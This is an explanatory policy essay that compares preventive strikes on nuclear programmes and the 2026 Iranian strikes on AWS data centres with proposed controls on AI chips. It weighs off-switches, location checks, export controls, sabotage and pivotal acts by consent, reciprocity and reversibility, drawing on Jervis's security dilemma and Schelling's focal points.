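On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, and it had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, so people often present the raid as a success.

Research since then has made that much less clear. Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), argued that the reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material, especially with French technicians and international inspectors on site. Iraq's effort grew after the attack, from about 400 scientists to 7,000 according to figures Reiter cites. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources for *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) and found that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the raid.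 Saddam Hussein secretly started one afterwards. It relied on enriching uranium, which was slower and harder than using a reactor, but inspectors overlooked most of it until the 1991 Gulf War.

Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's reactor closed one route to a nuclear weapon and made Iraq more determined to find another. Defenders of the raid can reply that Saddam Hussein might have started a weapons programme anyway and, with a working reactor, finished it sooner. The historical record can't settle this. The outcome also depends on the target. Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and nobody has found evidence that Syria built another one. Syria was weaker than Iraq had been in 1981 and had relied heavily on North Korean help.

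The attacks on Iran are a larger and more recent test. In June 2025 Israel and the US bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign that destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Croucher (2026), in *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*, recounts how far apart the first estimates of the setback were:

| Who gave the estimate | Setback to Iran's programme |
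|---|---|
| Leaked assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency | A few months |
| Pentagon spokesman, a week later | One to two years |
| President Trump | Decades |

The best estimate since then comes from US intelligence. Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters in May 2026 that analysts had thought Iran would need three to six months to build a bomb before the June 2025 attack, and nine months to a year after it. The attack therefore added somewhere between:

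9 − 6 = 3 months and 12 − 3 = 9 months

This is how long Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to, so time that passes before that decision doesn't count toward it. More than seventeen months after the attack, Iran isn't known to have built one. That could be because of the damage, fear of another attack, or a decision not to build one. Iran says it has never sought a bomb.

The US and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. According to Slattery and colleagues, the estimate had not changed after two months of war, partly because American forces concentrated on conventional military targets. Analysts also suggested that few major nuclear targets remained that were easy and safe to destroy.

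The parts of Iran's nuclear program that survived were mostly those it could move or bury. Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Most of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, according to ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). By one assessment, 265 to 287 kilograms of it are under the rubble at Isfahan. Croucher reports that American and Israeli officials believe Iran moved thousands of centrifuges to Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, after the June attack.

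A copy of a model's weights is easy to move and could survive the destruction of the cluster. Chips are bulkier and would be difficult to save from a bombed building, but a state that expected an attack could remove some of them first.

The bombing also left the outside world knowing much less about Iran's programme. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that morning. They still haven't seen the plant and don't know exactly where it is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran hasn't let them return to any of the bombed sites. In November 2026 it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring couldn't proceed while it faced military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot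 proceed* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director, said that month that the agency didn't know where Iran's nuclear material was, and that Tehran now made the inspectors' return conditional on a wider agreement (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026)).

A state that has been bombed may decide that inspectors help its enemies choose targets, and refuse to admit them. Bombing one cluster could therefore make the next one harder to find, which is a problem for any treaty that relies on both inspections and the threat of force.

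Israel has killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists, and Albright told Reuters that although nobody can bomb knowledge, "know-how certainly can be destroyed." He thinks the killings have made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. This loss of expertise may be the most lasting setback, and it is the one nobody could reverse if the suspicion behind the killings turned out to be false. US intelligence analysts concluded in July 2026 that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

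### The attacks on data centres in the Gulf

The war also led to the first known military attacks on large commercial data centres. Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, the day after the US and Israel began their campaign, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. AWS reported structural damage, power failures, and water damage from firefighting.

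Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power and cooling, so that a customer's services can keep running if one zone fails. The attacks disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. According to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026), customers that reported outages included three large Emirati banks, the payment platforms Hubpay and Alaan, the data company Snowflake and the ride-hailing service Careem. Some affected companies did little business in the Middle East and hadn't known that their work ran through the region.

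Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said the sites supported the enemy's military and intelligence activities. State media added that American forces used AI systems hosted by AWS, including Anthropic's Claude, to analyse intelligence and simulate war, but UNIDIR found no public information on whether these sites were used for this.

American and Israeli forces reportedly responded on 5 March by bombing at least two data centres in Tehran (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026, *In the Line of Fire*). Iranian news agencies later publicly listed dozens of other sites in the Middle East as "enemy technology infrastructure". In April AWS lost a second availability zone in Bahrain, which took its whole Bahrain region offline.

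On 21 July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Bahrain said it had intercepted the attack. Nobody could check the claim from AWS's public status page, because it had listed the Bahrain region as disrupted since March (International Business Times, *Iran Claims Cruise Missile Strike Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain*, 2026).

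In mid-September, one damaged site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). On 15 September, AWS announced that it couldn't recover data held only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three UAE zones. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that work continued on the other two UAE zones and that AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

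Customers with copies elsewhere did much better. AWS said most had been able to resume operations in other regions, from backups or from data they could still reach (Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). But some Gulf laws require companies to keep sensitive data inside the country. Abuwasel had warned in March that companies that kept their backups in the same region to comply with such laws could lose their data permanently.

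The physical damage is repairable in principle, and AWS is replacing the equipment. The Gulf's attempt to become a centre for AI may be harder to repair. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a huge data centre complex in the UAE but still hadn't signed a lease by September, according to MSN. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering underground data centres. These would be harder to bomb and to inspect by satellite long after the war has ended. Amazon seems to have absorbed the loss easily, as it still plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure.

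These attacks were acts of war by a country under attack, not a trial of strikes against dangerous AI. Nobody has suggested that Iran wanted to stop a training run. RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to harm the Gulf states and American companies, to learn about or interfere with military systems, and to disrupt daily life. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites served American or Israeli forces.

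Iran's attacks on AWS provide no evidence that threatening to bomb a cluster would deter its owner, because Iran made no demand about AI that anyone could have met. They also don't show how long bombing would stop an AI project. The known victims were mostly banks and other businesses, whose records may exist in only a few places, whereas a frontier developer could probably resume from a copy at another site. AWS also had little reason to rebuild quickly while Iran was still threatening to attack, so the length of the outage isn't a reliable guide.

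A few drones can put a large commercial data centre out of use for more than six months, and an attack by one government can lead to an attack by another within days. An enforcer that bombed a cluster by mistake could pay for a new building, but it couldn't undo any retaliation that followed.

### An off-switch and the power it leaves behind

An off-switch appears to avoid most of these problems. If a regulator stops issuing licences and later decides it was wrong, it can issue new ones, and undamaged chips will start working again without anyone having to rebuild anything or guess what survived.

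Ending a shutdown does not recover the time lost to it. If governments used Buterin's proposed switch to cut the world's compute by 90% or more for two years, researchers could restart their work afterwards, but patients who needed a treatment in the meantime might not live to receive it. Countries would also adapt, as China did to export controls. After one long shutdown, any state that could make chips without the switch would have a strong reason to do so, even if everyone agreed the shutdown had been justified.

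The power to use the switch is much harder to undo than any single use of it, though how much harder depends on the design. A later update can remove a licence check in firmware, but one built into the chip itself, as in Petrie's embedded design, will remain until the owner replaces the chip. Each new generation of chips would also have the switch unless governments stopped requiring it.

An institution that holds the signing keys for AI chips would be harder to abolish than an ordinary regulator. Companies can carry on after a legislature abolishes their regulator, but chips that need a new signature every week would stop working if no one signed. A government that had lost trust in the key holders would therefore have to build a replacement before it could remove them.

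The holders could give up their power by publishing the private keys, which would let every owner license its own chips. This would also be irreversible, because nobody can make a published key secret again. If the danger returned, governments would need new keys, and they might need new chips if the switches were built into the hardware.

Lawmakers sometimes give emergency powers an expiry date, and designers could similarly build chips that stop requiring a licence after a certain amount of use. But a chip whose licence requirement ended after five years could be used for forbidden work in the sixth, when better algorithms would let it achieve more. Governments might also keep renewing the licence requirement for new chips. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in 2023 to demand reports on AI training, dates from 1950, and Congress has repeatedly renewed it for purposes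 its drafters could not have foreseen.

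## Whether a sharp line separates defence from reshaping the world

People who support some control over AI chips usually want limits on it. Many would accept defensive hardening, such as patching a hospital's software, but reject a pivotal act, in which one AI project stops all the others by destroying their chips. If a sharp line separated defence from reshaping the world, they could use it to decide which of the measures in between to accept.

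### Scoring the measures

The table scores each measure on consent, reciprocity and reversibility. "Partly" marks an entry that people could reasonably dispute, and the main reason follows it. If a measure has several versions, the table scores the best-known one. The off-switch is Buterin's version, which needs weekly signatures from three international bodies. The sabotage is the kind that rivals threaten under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), and the strike is one that MIRI's draft treaty would allow.

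| Measure | Consent | Reciprocity | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Yes | Partly. The EU exempts military systems. | Yes |
| Registration | Yes | Partly. A national register may leave out military clusters. | Partly. A government can close the register, but a rival that has copied it keeps the addresses. |
| Permission to train | Yes | Partly. A government may not need a permit for its own models. | Partly. A developer can train later but may have lost its lead. |
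| Export control | Partly. Buyers accept the terms of a licensed sale, but a refused buyer has agreed to nothing. | No | Partly. Sales can resume, but the buyer's country may have built its own industry by then. |
| Cloud customer checks | Partly. Customers sign a contract, but their governments had no say in the American rule. | No | Yes |
| Location verification | Partly. Buyers agree to it, but few have another source of good chips. | No | Yes |
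| Shared off-switch | Partly. The major powers would sign, but chip owners and smaller countries might have no say. | Yes | Partly. Chips restart at once, but nobody recovers the lost time. |
| Sabotage | No | Partly. Each side leaves its own projects exposed, but neither promises anything. | Partly. A developer can reload a saved model, but the attacker can't recall its malware. |
| Kinetic strike | Partly. Members accept strikes in advance, but the treaty also allows strikes on states that never joined. | Partly. The training caps bind every member, but the US and China could block findings against themselves. | No |
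| Pivotal act | No | No | No |

The three tests of consent, reciprocity and reversibility fail at different steps. Permission to train is the last step with full consent, and a treaty-backed missile strike has more consent behind it than covert sabotage, although it does more damage. The American rules on exports, cloud customers and location are not reciprocal, but the shared off-switch is fully reciprocal even though it is more forceful. Reversibility is already in doubt at registration, but it disappears completely only with a missile strike.

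Someone who insists on reciprocity could therefore accept an off-switch for every chip in the world but reject a simple location check. Someone who cares only whether the damage can be repaired might prefer a week of sabotage to a permit that arrives two years late. The scores also depend on who runs the measure. If Washington alone controlled the off-switch, it would fail on reciprocity and, for most of the world, on consent.

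### The security dilemma

Even a state that wants only to defend itself can frighten others. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A homeowner can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. But Britain once needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, and any navy that size could also cut Germany off from its colonies.

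How bad the dilemma gets depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether outsiders can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. Jervis combines these into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell them apart | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but all sides may still manage to be safe |
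| Everyone can tell them apart | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives some warning | Doubly stable |

He doubts that anyone can define an offensive weapon in the abstract, but thinks people can often compare two weapons. A fortress can't be used to invade. Heavy mobile guns are most useful to an army that has to break through fortifications, and weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. By these standards, a vaccine stockpile is defensive, and a pivotal act, which works best as a surprise, is clearly offensive. Large clusters are much harder to classify, because the chips used to find flaws in a country's own software can also be used to find them in a rival's.

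Defences can sometimes threaten a rival. Nuclear deterrence relied on each side's ability to destroy the other's cities, so a missile shield over one side's cities alarmed the other, because the shielded state could attack without fear of retaliation. A bunker around a data centre is ambiguous in the same way. The RAND researchers who reject MAIM recommend protecting data centres to keep the peace, but a rival that relies on sabotage would see the bunker as preparation for a race.

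### Acting on one's own assets or on another's

One candidate line would let governments and companies do what they like with their own property and leave other people's alone. Its best defence is that everyone already understands ownership. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, models this with a game in which two people want the same thing. If both claim it, each loses 1 point. If one claims it and the other gives way, the claimant gains 9 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows who should give way, one stable result is that each claims it nine times out of ten, which on average earns each claimant:

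0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0

The fight uses up the whole value of the prize. If both sides accept that one of them is the owner, they avoid the fight, even if the original reason for ownership was arbitrary.

Ownership is less clear with chips, however. A data centre in Johor owns its hardware, the chipmaker holds the key that signs the firmware, and the US government claims a say over where the chip goes next. If the chipmaker refused to sign an update, it would only be deciding how to use its own key, but the data centre's hardware might stop working as a result.

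Denial is a harder case, because the US can refuse to sell American chips without touching anything Chinese. Suppose it refuses every year, China never catches up, and American AI becomes strong enough to make the lead permanent. China's position would then have changed as completely as after a pivotal act, even though no single refusal looked like one.

At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan wanted a heavy-cruiser fleet 70% as large as the American one, but the US would accept only 60%. According to Jervis, the Japanese spokesman said the difference made an American attack possible, so insisting on it suggested that the US wanted to keep that option. American naval officers agreed that the lower ratio would endanger Japan's supremacy in its home waters. The gap in AI compute is now much larger, with five American companies owning about fourteen times as much as all Chinese companies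 together.

Supporters of export controls can fairly answer that China is still free to build its own chips and is doing so. The controls have slowed it down, but permanent denial is still hypothetical. Some people, though, do want an American lead to end in control of AI worldwide. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a scenario, based on earlier proposals, in which the US government races ahead to "establish unilateral control over global AI development". It rates the risk of war in that scenario as high. A supporter who wants export controls only for defence would need to say when the US should stop widening the gap.

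### Gathering information or removing ability

Another possible line separates measures that inform a government from measures that stop an owner from doing something. The best argument for this line is that measures that only inform leave the decision with the owner. If a location check wrongly places a chip in Shenzhen, an official can phone the data centre while the chip keeps working.

Location checks are also becoming a normal part of business. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that some cloud companies abroad would have to confirm where its chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Ping-based checks would be inexpensive for a large chipmaker. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) estimates that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop, and the servers to send the pings between $2.5 million and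 $12.5 million a year.

Suppose a second firmware update makes any chip shut down if it hasn't confirmed its location for 30 days. The hardware is the same and the owner may notice no difference for a month, but the location check can now disable the chip.

Researchers already describe hardware that could go from monitoring chips to restricting them. Ansari notes that the H100 has counters that record how many operations it performs, and that extra logic could hold those counts below a licensed maximum. Ansari considers this approach weak against a determined owner, because engineers designed the counters for debugging and firmware can access them. Petrie and colleagues propose a sealed device that could verify claims about a chip's work or enforce rules on it, depending on the device's firmware.

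*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could add location checks to such a device in less than a year. It adds that a strong version of the device would make the checks unnecessary, because governments could control the chip wherever it was. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists location verification and remote enforcement together as features that an agreement between chipmaking states could require.

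Nvidia would draw the line by whether the user controls the mechanism. In its 2025 post on kill switches, it accepts features that find or wipe a lost phone, because they are optional and the user operates them, but rejects a switch built permanently into a chip. Nvidia's own new location requirement falls between these, because a cloud provider agrees to it by contract but presumably can't turn it off and keep buying chips.

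Designers could make the line between information and control firmer by putting the location key in a component that cannot stop the chip, publishing the code, and requiring the owner's signature on every update. The signature requirement would help protect a buyer from an off-switch added later, but it would also let a smuggler who owned the chip refuse an update that fixed a flaw in the location check. A government trying to stop smuggling would therefore want updates that the owner cannot refuse.

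### Holding a power or using it

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* distinguishes an off-switch from a halt. The off-switch is the technology, laws and institutions that would let the world stop dangerous AI development, and a halt is actually stopping it. MIRI wants both, but argues that even people who oppose a halt should want humanity to be able to choose one. This is the best defence of a line between holding a power and using it, because people who disagree about the danger can still agree to prepare, and preparing does not by itself stop anyone's work.

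The power to stop chips can influence people even when nobody uses it, which blurs the line between defence and reshaping the world. Petrie's security blocks start with no authorisation each time the chip powers on, so the key holder has to keep approving the chip's work and can stop it by doing nothing. A cloud company that depended on those approvals would think carefully before criticising the key holder, even if the key holder had never refused one.

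The British navy had the same effect on Germany. Jervis calls it an important instrument of coercion whether or not Britain meant it to be one, since German trade was vulnerable to it in every quarrel, which gave Britain influence even without using force.

Reciprocity makes such a power less alarming to a rival, though not harmless. The US and China could each hold a key that the other needed to start its largest training runs, so neither could block the other's runs without risking the same in return. In Buterin's soft pause, the key holders could stop one country's chips only by stopping everyone's.

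### Stopping short of force or using it

The use of force is the most familiar candidate for the line, and the UN Charter already forbids it between states in most cases. Force can kill people, which is irreversible, and a bombed government may feel it has to retaliate.

Force is not a reliable measure of harm. A drone strike on an unfinished data centre at night might injure nobody, while a two-year shutdown of most of the world's AI chips could delay treatments for millions of patients without any violence. Cyberattacks are also hard to classify as force, because some destroy hardware and others only corrupt a model.

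A government would therefore need a different scale to rank measures by the damage they do. The advantage of drawing the line at the use of force is that both sides can usually see when somebody has crossed it.

### Whether defence needs global monitoring

Defensive hardening seems to avoid these problems because it controls nobody, but some people who worry about AI catastrophe doubt that it is enough. Even if a careful developer makes its own systems safe and uses them to repair security flaws elsewhere, one careless developer on another continent could still release something that those repairs don't stop. On this view, defence must also include worldwide monitoring of dangerous projects and some way to stop them. The measures would start with voluntary standards and regulation and escalate, in an emergency, to sanctions, cyberattacks or military threats.

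The argument resembles one from the early nineteenth century. As Jervis recounts, the Austrian statesman Metternich held that a mistake inside one state could disturb its neighbours, so great powers had a duty to supervise the governments of smaller ones. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait until an aggressor showed itself, and it rejected the doctrine. If an AI disaster could start anywhere and reach everyone, no country would have the protection the sea gave Britain, and every great power could claim the duty to supervise that Metternich described.

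A defence that pursues threats to their source also tends to expand. The British politician Arthur Balfour complained that each time he discussed the defence of India, the gateways Britain had to guard were further from India. Monitoring could similarly spread from frontier clusters to smaller ones, and then to the researchers who design better algorithms.

A government that expects a rival to deploy very powerful AI soon can accept the deployment, negotiate limits beforehand, or threaten to stop it. Accepting it leaves the rival to decide how careful to be, and threats could start a war, so negotiation may be the least bad choice. The two governments would have to agree on how to test the AI and what it may do. Medical research would be easy to approve. Preventing catastrophes could involve watching other countries' laboratories and interfering with their weapons, so the first government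 might object most to this use, even though it sounds defensive and harmless.

Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks advanced AI could make defence both strong and recognisable as defence. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he argues that AI could move rivals from the most dangerous of Jervis's four worlds to the most stable. AI systems would design weapons that can only defend, and inspection methods that let each side confirm this without learning the other's secrets.

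Drexler illustrates the incentives with invented scores. Each side gets 95 if both choose verifiable defence. If one side dominates, it gets 100 and the loser gets −100. For a state that wins a race for dominance with probability p and otherwise loses it, racing is worth:

100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

The expected payoff from racing exceeds 95 only if p, the chance of winning, is above 97.5%, so a government would have to be almost certain of winning before it preferred the race. Drexler concedes that the small gap between 95 and 100 is based on material wealth and may undervalue the pleasure of crushing an enemy.

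He would let either side press the other to accept the arrangement, mainly by warning about the dangers of the race rather than threatening punishment. If a rival understood the offer and still refused, he would take that as a sign of possible hostile intent. But the rival might simply distrust inspection tools that its opponent's AI had designed.

MIRI doubts that defence can win in some fields, such as biology, where weapons look much easier to make than to stop. Drexler answers that even if nobody could stop an engineered pandemic, AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and step in before anyone made the organism. He admits that this immediately suggests a dystopia, but hopes that carefully limited transparency can prevent one. His plan may well be safer than an arms race, but it would still reshape the world, since somebody would be watching every laboratory that makes DNA.

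### Vague boundaries and useful ones

Even if these hard cases show that the measures themselves don't divide sharply into defence and reshaping the world, people may still be able to draw a useful line between the two.

A concept can have clear cases without having a sharp boundary. Philosophers illustrate this with a heap of sand. Taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a million grains make a heap and a single grain doesn't. Similarly, a regulator could slow a chip by 1%, then by another 1%, until it stopped. No single step would turn an adjustment into a shutdown, even though a chip at 99% of its normal speed still works, unlike one that has stopped.

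Diplomats had this argument at the disarmament talks between the world wars. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that the lack of a fine line didn't stop practical people from seeing that some things were "well on this or that side of the line".

Laws often put a precise number on a vague difference. People mature gradually, but many countries let them vote from their eighteenth birthday. Similarly, the US remote-access rule starts to apply to a cluster at about 761 H100s, although one more chip makes no real difference at that size. A precise number is useful because a data centre's operator can tell which side of it the facility is on, and a small error near the boundary does little harm.

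Simon's reply works only if enough of the real cases are clear. Jervis thinks nobody could have separated offensive from defensive forces in Europe for most of the period from 1871 to 1914, and the interwar talks failed after negotiators spent much of their time on the distinction. Reporting a cluster's address and burning all the world's GPUs are clear cases, but hardly anyone is arguing about them. Governments are arguing about location checks, remote access and permits, which all fall in between. The reasoning about vagueness shows that a useful line is possible, but not where to put it.

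### Why force attracts agreement

The economist Schelling (1980, first published 1960), in *Strategy of Conflict*, studied how people settle on a limit when they can't fully negotiate one. He asked people to divide $100 with a partner without communicating. If their claims added up to more than $100, both got nothing. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50. In another game, players acted as two commanders who had to choose the same boundary on a map. Most drew it along the river, and the 15 who didn't drew 14 different lines.

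An option that stands out in this way is called a focal point. It need not be fair, and Schelling notes that it may even favour one side, but each side must expect the other to expect it. He concludes that unspoken limits have to differ from the alternatives in kind, because a difference of degree gives nobody a reason to stop at one point instead of the next. The armies of the Second World War kept to "no gas", whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom.

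Compute thresholds mark differences of degree. The main ones in law and proposals range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and two governments picking a number without talking could easily choose different ones. A treaty can fix a number, but in a crisis with no treaty, "no attacks on data centres" is a simple rule in the same way as "no poison gas".

The law also supports this line, and a breach is easy to notice. Myerson explains that such a line holds because each side wants to avoid creating the expectation of a wider conflict. Each side only has to believe that there is no obvious place to stop beyond the line, even if it doesn't trust the other's intentions.

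The same logic makes these limits fragile. Schelling warned that the main restraint on nuclear weapons in a limited war might disappear the first time somebody used one. Iran has already attacked Amazon's data centres, so nobody can say that data centres have always been off limits. A rule against peacetime attacks on AI projects could still survive, because Iran's attacks came during a war and had nothing to do with restraining AI.

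Governments can also strengthen or weaken a convention by what they treat as normal. Schelling's example was a programme to use nuclear explosives for moving earth, which would have made nuclear weapons seem more ordinary. If chipmakers began to disable chips remotely whenever a customer missed a payment, a government's off-switch would seem more ordinary too.

### Conduct just short of the line

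A line set by convention can encourage any action that stops just short of it. The US supported the French war in Indochina with equipment but no troops, and Schelling cites this as a limit that others could recognise. That limit still allowed a great deal of help, and a decade later American combat troops were fighting in Vietnam. Nvidia responded to the first US export controls by designing chips slightly below the limits. If force were the only line, a government could bribe a rival's engineers, corrupt its training data and cut off its chips for decades, and still claim that it had respected the rule.

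Much of this would happen even without a line. Governments spied on and sabotaged each other long before AI was a concern, and a limit that stops only missile strikes still prevents the damage that is hardest to repair. The objection is more persuasive as a reason to add a second limit. "No interference with another state's training runs" would be as simple as "no attacks on data centres", but much harder to keep. When a training run fails, its developer may not know whether sabotage or a software bug caused it, and a convention can't coordinate the two sides if they don't agree on whether it has been broken.

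Neither limit would restrict a policy of denial. A state could refuse to sell chips to its rivals, leave their data centres and training runs alone for decades, and still end up in sole control of the most powerful AI.
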